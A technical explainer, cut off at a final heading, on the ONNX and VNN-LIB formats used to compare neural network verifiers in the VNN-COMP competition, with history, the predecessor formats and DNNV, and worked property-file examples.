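# VNN-LIB and ONNX: Shared Input Formats for Comparing Neural Network Verifiers

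## What a verifier is asked, and what the two files contain

A neural network verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a trained network satisfies a stated property or to find an input that violates it. Many verifiers now read the same two files, one containing the network in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format and the other containing the property in a small language named VNN-LIB. These formats became the standard pair through the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has been held every year since 2020 and has used both since 2021. The organisers run every tool themselves, on rented cloud machines of roughly equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools in the latest edition.

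### The verification problem

For a verifier, a network is a function f that takes m numbers and returns n numbers. In an image classifier, m is the number of pixel values and n the number of classes, with one score per class. A property of f has two parts: a region of inputs P (the precondition) and a condition Q on the outputs (the postcondition). The property holds if every input in the region leads to an output that meets the condition:

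for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem this way and adds that P and Q are most often linear, for example upper and lower bounds on each number. Testing cannot settle such a question because the region usually contains far too many points to try one by one. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on inputs outside that sample.

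The standard property in the field is local robustness. Take an image x that the network assigns to class t, and a small radius ε. The network is locally robust at x if no change of at most ε per pixel value makes it choose another class:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ f(x′)ᵢ = t.

The bars with the subscript ∞ stand for the largest change in any single pixel value. The region is therefore a box centred on x, in which each value can move up or down by up to ε independently of the others. The argmax picks the class with the highest score. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), the condition Q therefore amounts to n − 1 inequalities, f(x′)ₜ > f(x′)ᵢ, one for each rival class i. In one VNN-COMP benchmark of small image transformers, ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of 256 brightness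 levels. A proof covers only one box around one image, so a robustness benchmark typically consists of a hundred or so separate questions about the same network.

Other properties come from the network's purpose. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, uses a controller that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The network takes five measurements, including the distance to another aircraft, the angles between the two and their speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". One property is that the network's advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Here P is a set of five intervals, one per measurement, and the property involves no reference image.

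### Searching for a violation

Verifiers work on the negation of the property. "Every input in the region meets the condition" is true exactly when no input in the region breaks it, so the question put to the tool (the query) is whether there is such an input:

is there an x with P(x) and not Q(f(x))?

The two definite answers take their names from logic solvers. "Sat", for satisfiable, means that a violating input exists, so the property fails. "Unsat" means that none exists, so the property is proved. Newcomers easily mix these up because "unsat" sounds negative.

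Negation also turns the "and" in the formula into "or". Robustness requires the right class to outscore every rival, so a violation needs only one rival to match its score. For the image set CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the query has 99 alternatives. VNN-LIB has no way to write "for every input", so whoever writes the property file has to negate the property by hand, which Cordeiro and colleagues count among the language's weaknesses. If the writer forgets and writes the property itself, unsat would instead mean that no input in the region meets the condition.

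A sat answer is much easier for a third party to check than an unsat answer. A sat answer should come with a counterexample, a concrete input that satisfies the query, and anyone can run the network on it and look at the output. Since 2022, VNN-COMP has treated a sat answer as wrong if no valid counterexample comes with it. An unsat answer is a claim about every point in the region, so no single run of the network can confirm it. A failed search for counterexamples doesn't prove it either, because fast methods for finding adversarial inputs can miss ones that exist. Ladner and colleagues describe machine-checkable proofs of unsat answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

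### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. A complete verifier also reaches the correct definite answer on every query, given enough time and memory. An incomplete one may answer "unknown" for a true property, usually because it computes with approximations.

A network small enough to check by hand shows where the "unknown" comes from. Let it have one input and one output, with

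y = Relu(x) − Relu(x − 1),

where Relu is the common operation that replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers alone. Let the region be 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and the condition y ≤ 1.5. The property is true, since y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Now suppose that a verifier tracks only the range of each intermediate value. The first Relu lies between 0 and 2, the second between 0 and 1, and the difference can therefore be no larger than 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5. The method has lost the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

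One remedy is to cut the region into pieces. On the pieces from 0 to 1, from 1 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 2, the same crude arithmetic gives upper bounds of 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which proves the property. This is the idea behind branch and bound, which the best-performing tools of 2026 combine with better bounds and graphics processors. However, the number of pieces can grow very large. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) classifies complete verification of the most popular kinds of network and property as NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential running times in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers exist because a quick "unknown" is often more useful than waiting indefinitely for an exact answer.

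A program that implements a sound algorithm may still give wrong answers. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect or that lacked its counterexample. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier that is sound for a network over exact real numbers is not necessarily sound for that network when a machine runs it in rounded arithmetic.

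### The network file

An ONNX file stores a network as a graph of operators. An operator is one kind of computation step: MatMul multiplies matrices, Conv performs the convolution of image networks, Relu does what the last example described. Written out in the informal notation of ONNX's own introduction for newcomers, the small network above looks like this:

```
Input:        float[1,1] x
Initializer:  float[1,2] W1 = [[1, 1]]
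              float[2]   b  = [0, -1]
              float[2,1] W2 = [[1], [-1]]

h = MatMul(x, W1)
s = Add(h, b)
r = Relu(s)
y = MatMul(r, W2)

Output:       float[1,1] y
```

Each of the four lines in the middle is a node, which is one call to an operator. The nodes are connected by names, so Add takes the h that the first MatMul produced. The ONNX specification forbids cycles and requires the nodes to be ordered so that every value exists before another node uses it. The initializers are constants stored in the file. In a trained network they hold the weights, and there may be many millions of them. Everything that flows through the graph is a tensor, an array with an element type (here 32-bit floating-point numbers) and a shape. The graph's inputs and outputs must each have a name, a type and a shape, but the author may leave exact dimensions open, for instance when the number of images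 per run can vary. ONNX stores all of this in a compact binary file rather than as readable text.

The file also carries an opset number, which is the version of the operator set that the graph was written for. ONNX's *API Reference* gives opset 28 as the current number for release 1.23.0. Operators can change between versions. Add was redefined in versions 6, 7, 13 and 14, so a graph that declares opset 15 uses the Add of version 14, and a graph that declares opset 12 uses the Add of version 7. A program that reads the file must therefore identify which operators occur in it and which version of each applies. ONNX has no formal semantics, so the program's developers rely on written documentation for what each operator does.

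### SMT-LIB, the model for the property file

VNN-LIB borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula about numbers or other data has a solution. The SMT-LIB initiative dates from 2003 and maintains a library of more than 400,000 test problems. Its founders expected a common language and library to make solvers easier to compare, and Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026) judge in *The SMT-LIB Standard* that this has largely happened. A file in the language is a series of bracketed expressions with the operator in front, so `(<= x 2.0)` means x ≤ 2. The designers chose this Lisp-like form mainly because programs can parse it easily. The user declares variables, asserts formulas about them, and asks whether all the assertions can be true together. To prove that a conclusion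 follows from a set of assumptions, the beginners' tutorial for the solver cvc5 has the user assert the assumptions and the negation of the conclusion, then check that the solver returns `unsat`, meaning that they cannot all be true. Verifiers use the same method.

In SMT-LIB the query about the small network reads:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(assert (>= x 0.0))
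(assert (<= x 2.0))
(assert (= y (- (ite (> x 0.0) x 0.0)
                (ite (> x 1.0) (- x 1.0) 0.0))))
(assert (> y 1.5))
(check-sat)
```

The first line selects a fragment of logic, linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Two assertions give the region. The long assertion after them encodes the network, with each Relu written as an if-then-else (`ite`), and the last assertion gives the negated condition, y > 1.5. The correct answer is unsat.

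Writing the network as a formula is fine when it has two Relus, but impractical for the image classifier in one VNN-COMP benchmark, which has 138 million parameters. VNN-LIB therefore keeps the assertions about inputs and outputs and leaves the network to the ONNX file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that this split lets the verifier work on the same file that runs in deployment instead of a translation of it. The drawback is that a VNN-LIB file, unlike an SMT-LIB query, has no definite meaning until someone supplies a network, and in the first version of the format the file does not even name one.

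### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose one verifier proves a property in ten seconds and another takes a minute, or reports a counterexample. The difference is evidence about the tools only if both were given the same network function, region and condition, and read all three in the same way. Any of these can differ without anyone noticing.

Networks are trained in one framework and then exported for the verifier, and the function can change in the process. If two tools rely on different exporters, or one author rebuilds the network by hand for a tool with its own input format, the tools may be working on slightly different functions. Rewriting the tools to fit one framework can change the verification methods instead. Liu and colleagues reimplemented published methods in a single programming language for their survey, and they warn that some of their versions differ from the originals.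 In one case, the original method was complete and theirs is not.

The region depends on small conventions. Brix and colleagues define the robustness box by ε alone. Cordeiro and colleagues reproduce a robustness specification, written in a language named Vehicle, that also requires every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1. For a pixel at 0.99 and an ε of 0.03, the first definition allows values up to 1.02 and the second stops at 1. A counterexample that needs the value 1.01 is therefore valid only under the first definition, and a tool that uses the second has less to prove.

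The term "robustness" is used for three different conditions on a network's output. Brix and colleagues require the right class to score strictly higher than every other class, whereas Szász and colleagues accept a tie. These two conditions differ by a single symbol, but a useless network that gives all classes the same score on every input is robust everywhere under the second and nowhere under the first. Cordeiro and colleagues require the output vector to move by no more than a distance δ, regardless of which class wins.

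VNN-COMP meets the first three requirements by giving every tool the same instance, which is one network file, one property file and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, for example one classifier with a hundred images. The fourth requirement, that every tool interprets the files the same way, depends on the programs that parse them, so identical files do not guarantee it. The first version of VNN-LIB had no formally defined syntax, and according to Roy and colleagues, solver developers implemented mutually incompatible variants of it.

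## Before shared formats: tool-specific inputs and the first competition, to 2020

Until 2021 most verifiers could not read each other's inputs. To compare two of them, a researcher had to convert the network to a second file format and restate the property, often in another programming language.

### The .nnet files of ACAS Xu

The oldest benchmark also supplied one of the oldest formats. ACAS Xu consists of 45 small networks that replace a lookup table of several gigabytes, as Bak explains in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020). The plain-text format for these networks, .nnet, dates from 2016. The small network of the previous section, y = Relu(x) − Relu(x − 1), looks like this as a .nnet file:

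```
// one input, two Relus, one output
2,1,1,2,
1,2,1,
0,
0.0,
2.0,
0.0,0.0,
1.0,1.0,
1.0,
1.0,
0.0,
-1.0,
1.0,-1.0,
0.0,
```

The line after the comment gives the numbers of layers, inputs and outputs and the size of the largest layer. The next line gives the size of every layer, and the one after that holds a flag that programs now ignore. The following two lines hold the smallest and largest input values from training, and the two after those hold normalisation constants. The weights and biases fill the rest of the file, starting on the ninth line.

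No line in the file specifies an operation, so programs that read the format put a Relu after every layer except the last. JuliaReach's *FileFormats module* documents this convention for its own reader. The format therefore cannot represent a sigmoid or a connection that skips a layer.

The normalisation constants are easy to get wrong. Whoever runs the network must first subtract a mean from each input and divide by a range. For example, with a mean of 20,000 and a range of 60,000, a distance of 1,500 reaches the first layer as −0.308. A property that bounds the distance at 1,500 describes the right region only if the verifier also normalises its inputs or the person who converted the network built normalisation into it. People still had to ask whether inputs needed normalising. When Botoeva (2020), in *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, offered aircraft networks to a related competition, Stanley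 Bak, who develops the verifier nnenum, asked whether they existed in ONNX and whether the inputs needed scaling. The replies pointed to a simulation script and to converters for the training framework Keras.

### How the tools took their properties

A .nnet file doesn't include the property to be verified. The properties were part of the source code in both Neurify and Reluplex, the 2017 verifier that made ACAS Xu a benchmark. A user with a new property therefore had to write code for it and recompile the verifier.

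Properties in source code also leave conventions unstated. An image classifier picks the class with the highest score, but an ACAS Xu network recommends the advice with the lowest. In Bak's statement of the "clear of conflict" property, the output is unsafe if the score for "clear" is less than or equal to each of the other four. Anyone who re-enters that property for a second tool and assumes the network picks the highest score tests a different claim.

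Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, list the inputs of thirteen verifiers:

| Verifier | Network | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | its own .nnet variant | in the source code |
| Neurify | its own .nnet variant | in the source code |
| Planet, BaB, BaBSB | RLV | RLV |
| MIPVerify | Julia calls | Julia calls |
| DeepZono, DeepPoly, RefineZono, RefinePoly | part of ONNX, or two formats of their own | Python calls |
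| Marabou | Reluplex's .nnet or part of ONNX | Python calls |
| nnenum | part of ONNX | Python calls |
| VeriNet | part of ONNX, or Neurify's .nnet | Python calls |

RLV is a text format that holds both the network and the property. The Python calls differ from tool to tool, so VeriNet can't use a property script written for nnenum. The tools listed as accepting "part of ONNX" also accepted different parts of it. Shriver and colleagues counted 22 supported operators for ERAN (the program that contains the four analyses in the fifth row), 15 for nnenum, and 12 each for Marabou and VeriNet.

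ERAN could also take a property from the command line. The documentation of ETH Zurich's *ERAN* gives commands of this form:

```
python3 . --netname net.onnx --domain deepzono
          --dataset mnist --epsilon 0.1
```

This command uses no property file. The data set's name selects 100 test images that come with the program, `--epsilon` sets the size of the box around each one, and ERAN's code contains the condition on the output. For ACAS Xu, the user passes a property number instead, such as `--specnumber 9`. Two other options set the mean and standard deviation for normalising images. If the user omits them, ERAN uses defaults, which may not match the values used in training. ERAN can also read a region from a file as a zonotope (roughly, a box with slanted sides), but only two of its four analyses support that.

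In 2019, users of Marabou, Reluplex's successor, could compile a query into the tool in C++, pass a .nnet file with a property in a simple text format, or build the query in Python around a saved TensorFlow model. The *Marabou Tutorial* (2026) demonstrates the tool with a single command that takes an ONNX file and a VNN-LIB file.

### Converting by hand

A 2017 code repository, oval-group's *PLNN verification*, shows what an early comparison required. It covers Reluplex, Planet and two methods of the group's own. One script converts the ACAS Xu networks from .nnet to RLV for the three solvers that can't read .nnet. Another converts the CollisionDetection benchmark from RLV to .nnet so that Reluplex can read it. A third generates the TwinStream benchmark in both formats. The group also added code to its own copy of Reluplex for extra experiments and wrote a separate run script for each solver.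 In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018), the same researchers described their work as "the first experimental comparison of existing algorithms".

By 2021 ACAS Xu existed in .nnet, RLV and ONNX, although the properties for the ONNX version were again in a verifier's source code. Few benchmarks received this much attention. Neurify's developers had published a benchmark around DAVE, a network that steers a car, with the network in Neurify's format and the properties in its code. According to Shriver and colleagues, no other verifier had used it, and they blame the format.

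### DNNV: one input for many verifiers

Shriver and colleagues' own remedy was a translator. DNNV takes a network in ONNX, a property in a small language named DNNP and the name of a verifier. It converts both inputs to whatever that verifier needs, runs it and reports the answer in a standard form. DNNP is embedded in Python, and the property of the small network could read:

```
from dnnv.properties import *
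N = Network("N")
Forall(x, Implies((0 <= x <= 2), N(x) <= 1.5))
```

The user writes the property itself, including the "for every", and the program negates it. A DNNP file can also import any Python package, for instance to load a test image with the same code that the network's trainers used. This is convenient for the user, but a tool then has to run Python, and perhaps download a data set, to determine what the property is.

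A shared language doesn't remove differences in convention either. In Shriver and colleagues' robustness example, for a data set of clothing images, the script divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.353 before applying ε. An ε of 0.1 therefore allows a change of about 0.035 on the original brightness scale. In ERAN, ε refers to the original scale, so the same number gives a box almost three times as wide in every direction.

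DNNV's first step is to simplify the graph, which means replacing operators that few verifiers support with more common ones. Batch normalisation is the main example. Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b and a batch normalisation then computes γ(z − μ)/σ + β, where all four Greek letters are constants once training is over. Substituting the first formula into the second gives a single ordinary layer with

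W′ = (γ/σ)W and b′ = γ(b − μ)/σ + β.

The new network computes the same function as the old one, apart from rounding. Other simplifications delete operators that do nothing, such as a Flatten applied to a tensor that is already flat.

The second step is to reduce the property to a kind that the verifier accepts. MIPVerify, for example, handles only local robustness. Shriver and colleagues require a clothing classifier to score "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker" whenever it chooses "coat". DNNV turns this into a robustness question by adding final layers that sort the network's outputs into violations and non-violations.

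It helps to see why ordinary layers can do this. A violation is an output y that satisfies ten linear inequalities: "coat" scores at least as high as each of the nine other classes, and "pullover" scores below "sneaker". Write each of them as aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ. Then the sum

r = Relu(a₁·y − b₁) + … + Relu(a₁₀·y − b₁₀)

is zero if y satisfies all ten and positive if it breaks any of them (ignoring exact ties). One Relu layer and one linear layer compute r. Give the extended network two classes, "violation" with a constant score of 0 and "no violation" with the score r, and the property holds if the network chooses "no violation" throughout the region. A more complicated property may become several such problems, which together are equivalent to the original.

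The last step, translation, writes the simplified network and the reduced property in the verifier's own format. About 2,000 of DNNV's 8,400 lines of code connect it to the thirteen verifiers. Planet took 437 lines, while BaB and BaBSB took 89 because they could reuse Planet's translator. If the verifier reports a violation, DNNV runs the network on the counterexample to confirm it.

To measure DNNV's effect, Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks from the literature on the thirteen verifiers. They excluded verifier-benchmark pairs that could not work with or without DNNV, all of which involved networks with activation functions other than ReLU. Of the remaining 223 pairs, 68 (30%) worked without DNNV and 166 (74%) worked with it. With DNNV, Planet worked on 16 benchmarks instead of 5, and nnenum worked on 13 instead of 1.

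These figures count whether a tool can be started on a benchmark. The study did not measure whether the tool then solves anything in reasonable time. A comparison through DNNV is also not quite like with like, since one verifier may receive the original network and another a version with extra layers. DNNV also needs someone to maintain its thirteen translators. The project record at Ecosyste.ms' *dnnv* gives version 0.6.0, from August 2022, as the one to cite, and shows no pull requests in its latest year. Later versions of DNNV accept VNN-LIB properties too, through an option listed on DNNV's *basic usage* page.

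### The first VNN-COMP

A competition could give the tools' developers a reason to agree on shared formats. On 28 February 2020 Changliu Liu and Taylor Johnson invited teams to a "friendly" event without rankings, which they hoped would lead to standard benchmarks and model formats. In *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation*, Johnson (2020) named ONNX and "the VNN-LIB initiative" among the means, and gave SMT-LIB as the example of what a standard had done for another field. The organisers planned to settle the benchmarks by the end of April, collect results by the end of June and discuss them at a workshop in July. The workshop, VNN20 (2020), was held online on 21 July, with scheduled time for discussing VNN-LIB.

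Eighteen teams had intended to take part before the pandemic, according to Bak, and eight did. Brix and colleagues count five benchmarks: ACAS Xu and four sets of image classifiers. Only one team attempted all five, and teams attempted three on average. The largest network had 855,600 parameters. Teams received the benchmarks through a public repository, VNN-COMP's *vnn comp*, and the organisers asked them to add scripts for running their tools. The competition did not require a format for properties until 2021.

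Each team ran its own tool on its own hardware and sent in the results. The machines had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so Brix and colleagues, who include organisers of the competition, call the reported results "incomparable". The 2020 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for control systems that had served as a model for the first competition, worked the same way. Johnson et al. (2020), in the ARCH-COMP report on systems with neural network controllers, tell readers to allow for differences in the teams' processors and in the efficiency of the tools' programming languages.

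Teams still compared their tools with others. SAIL (2020), a group at Imperial College London, noted that there was no ranking but reported that both of its tools were among the best on several benchmarks. Bak presented results from six tools on 186 ACAS Xu instances, with his group's own tool marked. Large gaps in such results probably reflect the methods, since Bak recalls that some of these instances took days in 2017 and others went unsolved. But one team may have ten times as many processors as another, so a speed difference of a few times is weak evidence about the algorithms.

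### Precedents and the first VNN-LIB proposals

Other branches of automated reasoning already had shared problem libraries. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) cite four as precedents: TPTP for automated theorem proving, SATLIB for the satisfiability of Boolean formulas, QBFLIB for Boolean formulas with "for all" and "there exists", and SMT-LIB. In their view, these libraries and the accompanying competitions contributed substantially to progress in each field.

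They also concede that networks are harder to standardise. SATLIB uses a format named DIMACS, in which the formula "(a or not b) and b" takes three lines:

```
p cnf 2 2
1 -2 0
2 0
```

The first line declares two variables and two clauses. Each further line is one clause, with a minus sign for "not" and a zero at the end, and the format includes little else. A network file, by contrast, has to describe dozens of operators, each with its own settings, and trained networks come from several frameworks. Demarchi and colleagues, from the universities of Genoa and Sassari, therefore developed CoCoNet alongside the standard. This graphical converter lets users import a network, attach properties to it and save the result as ONNX and VNN-LIB.

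Guidotti and Tacchella of the Genoa group put the VNN-LIB proposal online in 2019 with Pulina, Barrett, Katz and Narodytska. Barrett had also co-written the SMT-LIB standard, and Katz was the lead author of Reluplex. By early 2021 the draft combined 17 ONNX operators for networks with a subset of SMT-LIB for properties. It covered only networks with one input tensor and one output tensor, both flat lists of numbers, which Shriver and colleagues saw as a serious limit.

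SOCRATES, a rival proposal from 2020, put the network and the property in a single JSON file. Shriver and colleagues objected that this requires new conversion tools for every framework, and that checking a hundred properties of one large network means storing the network a hundred times.

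## VNN-LIB 1.0 and its adoption in 2021

The second VNN-COMP, in 2021, was the first in which every team had to read the same files, with networks in ONNX and properties in VNN-LIB. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) describe the aim as a fair comparison, which was not a goal of the friendly 2020 event. Each team also supplied a script that ran its tool on one instance, given the network file, the property file and the time limit.

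The organisers called for participants in February, settled the rules in March after a public discussion on GitHub, and collected benchmarks in April and May. Twelve teams submitted tools by the end of June, and the organisers presented the results on 19 July. Brix and colleagues justify the format rule on the practical ground that people can try several verifiers without much extra work only if all of them read the same kind of file.

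The extra work moved to the tools' developers. Stanley Bak's nnenum, which had taken properties as Python calls, gained a VNN-LIB reader that year. NV.jl, a toolbox that grew out of the survey code of Liu and colleagues, gained readers for both formats. DNNF, which only searches for counterexamples, loaded its files through DNNV. Brix and colleagues concede that writing a parser for large VNN-LIB files can take a long time, and they suspect that this effort and the growing variety of benchmarks discourage some teams. In 2022, 18 tools registered and 11 took part.

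### Why the network has its own file

Keeping the network out of the query avoids large formulas. It also allows reuse, the point on which Shriver and colleagues had criticised SOCRATES. The 186 ACAS Xu instances of 2021 combined 45 networks with ten properties. Four properties were checked on all 45 networks, and the other six on one network each. Storing networks and properties separately takes 45 network files and ten property files. If every query contained its network, the benchmark would need 186 files, each with a full copy of a network. Another 2021 benchmark, on networks that look up positions in a database, had network files of up to 336.5 megabytes.

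A separate graph also keeps the layers visible. Most verifiers go through a network layer by layer, computing bounds or sets of possible values. If the network were written as one long formula, they would first have to work out where the layers were. nnenum, for instance, can pass whole sets of inputs through the layers supported by ONNX Runtime, the widely used program that executes ONNX files.

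VNN-LIB 1.0 works less well for properties that concern two networks, because it allows only one. To express such a property, people merge the networks into a single ONNX file. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) objects that the merged file is no longer the one users deploy.

### The property file, line by line

ACAS Xu property 1 concerns a distant intruder. Alberti (2021), in *Add ACAS XU property #1 in why3 syntax*, gives its input region as five intervals, in the language of another verification platform. In the VNN-LIB of the competition, the declarations and the region look like this:

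```
; ACAS Xu property 1: variables and input region
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const X_2 Real)
(declare-const X_3 Real)
(declare-const X_4 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)
(declare-const Y_3 Real)
(declare-const Y_4 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.6))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6798577687))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_1 0.5))
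(assert (>= X_2 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
(assert (>= X_3 0.45))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
(assert (>= X_4 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_4 -0.45))
```

A semicolon starts a comment. Each `declare-const` line introduces one real variable, and the file needs one for every input and output value of the network. Only the names connect these variables to the network. X_0 to X_4 are the five inputs, and Y_0 to Y_4 are the five outputs.

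An image classifier's input is usually a tensor with several dimensions, so the numbering needs a rule. The competition's files follow row-major order, in which the last index changes fastest. For a colour image stored as 3 colours × 32 rows × 32 columns, the value for colour c, row i and column j is the variable with the number

k = 1024c + 32i + j.

X_0 to X_1023 therefore hold the first colour, row by row, and X_1024 is the top left pixel of the second.

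The bounds apply to the network's normalised inputs. With the rounded constants used earlier, the 0.6 in the file corresponds to a distance of 56,000. Someone who wrote 56,000 in the file instead would specify the wrong region, but every tool would still receive the same one.

As in SMT-LIB, all assertions in a file must hold together, so separate lines amount to an "and". The output part of property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, uses this. Since the lowest score wins and output 0 is the score for "clear of conflict", a violation is an input for which all four of these hold:

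```
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The only logical connectives are `and` and `or`, so the language has no "not" or "if … then", and it also has no "for every". Cordeiro and colleagues place the language inside the linear fragment of real arithmetic, so a formula may add variables and multiply them by constants but may not multiply two variables. The file also omits SMT-LIB's closing `(check-sat)` command, since running a verifier on the file already requests the check.

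VNN-LIB 1.0 has only one number type, `Real`. Networks normally run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, and Roy and colleagues criticise version 1.0 because users can't specify which kind of number the verifier should assume.

VNN-LIB files get long because each input needs a declaration and two bounds. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so with ten output declarations the file has 2,362 lines before the first output constraint. This fits Cordeiro and colleagues' description of a robustness file for such images as "a couple of thousand lines long". A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels needs more than 450,000 lines, so people generate the files with scripts. In 2021 the organisers encouraged benchmark authors to submit a script that could generate new random instances, so that teams could not tune their tools to the exact instances.

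Listing every pixel value makes the file long, but it also means the region doesn't depend on a data set or a script, as it could with ERAN and DNNP.

### A complete example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden Relus and two outputs:

h₁ = Relu(x₀ + x₁ − 1)
h₂ = Relu(x₀ − x₁)
y₀ = 1 + h₂
y₁ = 2h₁

The ONNX file, in the informal notation used earlier, contains:

```
Input:        float[1,2] x
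Initializer:  float[2,2] W1 = [[1, 1], [1, -1]]
              float[2]   b1 = [-1, 0]
              float[2,2] W2 = [[0, 2], [1, 0]]
              float[2]   b2 = [1, 0]

h = MatMul(x, W1)
s = Add(h, b1)
r = Relu(s)
t = MatMul(r, W2)
y = Add(t, b2)

Output:       float[1,2] y
```

The property is that y₀ > y₁ whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its negation is y₀ ≤ y₁, so the complete VNN-LIB file is:

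```
; is there an input in the unit square with y0 <= y1?
(declare-const X_0 Real)   ; first input, x0
(declare-const X_1 Real)   ; second input, x1
(declare-const Y_0 Real)   ; first output, y0
(declare-const Y_1 Real)   ; second output, y1

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

The answer is sat. At the corner (1, 1), h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, which gives y₀ = 1 and y₁ = 2. Inputs with y₀ ≤ y₁ fill about a tenth of the square, so a few dozen random guesses would almost certainly find a violation. Under the 2021 scoring rules, a violation that random tests or a simple attack could find was worth 1 point instead of 10.

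If both upper bounds are lowered from 1.0 to 0.6, x₀ + x₁ is at most 1.2, so h₁ is at most 0.2 and y₁ is at most 0.4. Since h₂ is never negative, y₀ is at least 1. No input can therefore make y₀ ≤ y₁, and the answer is unsat. A verifier can prove this using only the range of each intermediate value.

The answer changes at an upper bound of 0.75. At the point (0.75, 0.75), both outputs equal 1. The property requires y₀ to be strictly greater than the other output, so the tie violates it and the file correctly yields sat.

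Encoding a property's negation can cause trouble when the property allows an output to equal its limit. Roy and colleagues count strict comparisons such as `<` among the operations of version 1.0, but competition files normally use only `<=` and `>=`. For example, the output of the network y = Relu(x) − Relu(x − 1) rises to 1 and stays there. The property y ≤ 1 is true, and its exact negation is y > 1. A file that uses `(>= Y_0 1.0)` instead has the answer sat, with x = 1 as the supposed counterexample. The difference rarely matters for a real network, since an output seldom exactly equals the limit, but two tools that treat the boundary differently can disagree on such a query even if neither algorithm is faulty.

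### "Or" over "and"

For a classifier with ten classes and an image of class 3, the robustness query has nine alternatives, one for each rival class. The output part of the file is:

```
(assert (or
  (and (>= Y_0 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_1 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_2 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_4 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_5 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_6 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_7 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_8 Y_3))
  (and (>= Y_9 Y_3))
))
```

Bak and colleagues describe each case as one rival having the maximum output, which taken literally would need nine inequalities per case. It is enough to require that the rival score at least as high as class 3. If any rival does, the highest-scoring rival does too, so both versions have the same answer.

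Each single inequality is wrapped in an `and` because competition files use `or` in one fixed pattern, known as disjunctive normal form. The pattern is an `or` of cases, where each case is an `and` of simple constraints. It suits verifiers because each case is an ordinary problem with a region of inputs and a set of linear inequalities on the outputs, so the tool can work through the cases one at a time. It can answer `sat` as soon as one case has a solution, but must rule out every case before answering `unsat`.

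A second ACAS Xu property has cases with more than one inequality. The network must not recommend "strong left" or "strong right", which are outputs 3 and 4:

```
(assert (or
  (and (<= Y_3 Y_0) (<= Y_3 Y_1) (<= Y_3 Y_2))
  (and (<= Y_4 Y_0) (<= Y_4 Y_1) (<= Y_4 Y_2))
))
```

Brix and colleagues give the same condition as a formula but say it means that neither manoeuvre is the "worst option", although the network advises the option with the lowest score. A verifier checks only the inequalities, so the explanation doesn't affect its result.

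A case may also contain input constraints. Bak and colleagues mention properties that cover several input boxes at once, and the database benchmark has a list of input intervals, each with its own permitted output interval. Suppose that inputs from 0.1 to 0.2 must give outputs between 3 and 5. A violation is an output that is too low or too high, which makes two cases:

```
(and (>= X_0 0.1) (<= X_0 0.2) (<= Y_0 3.0))
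(and (>= X_0 0.1) (<= X_0 0.2) (>= Y_0 5.0))
```

Every further pair of intervals adds two more.

Some formulas grow much faster than that. For example, a property of a network with ten outputs might be violated when every output is outside its own interval, either below or above. As nested logic, this is an "and" of ten two-way choices and takes 20 inequalities. In disjunctive normal form, each combination of choices becomes a separate case, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases with ten inequalities each.

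By contrast, the Marabou team's 2021 benchmark needs no `or`. It tests whether an image can be pushed into one particular wrong class, the class whose number follows that of the correct class. For an image of class 3, a violation must give class 4 the top score, which nine plain assertions can express. This property is easier to satisfy than full robustness, since the network may still confuse the image with any of the other eight wrong classes.

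### The published description of 2023

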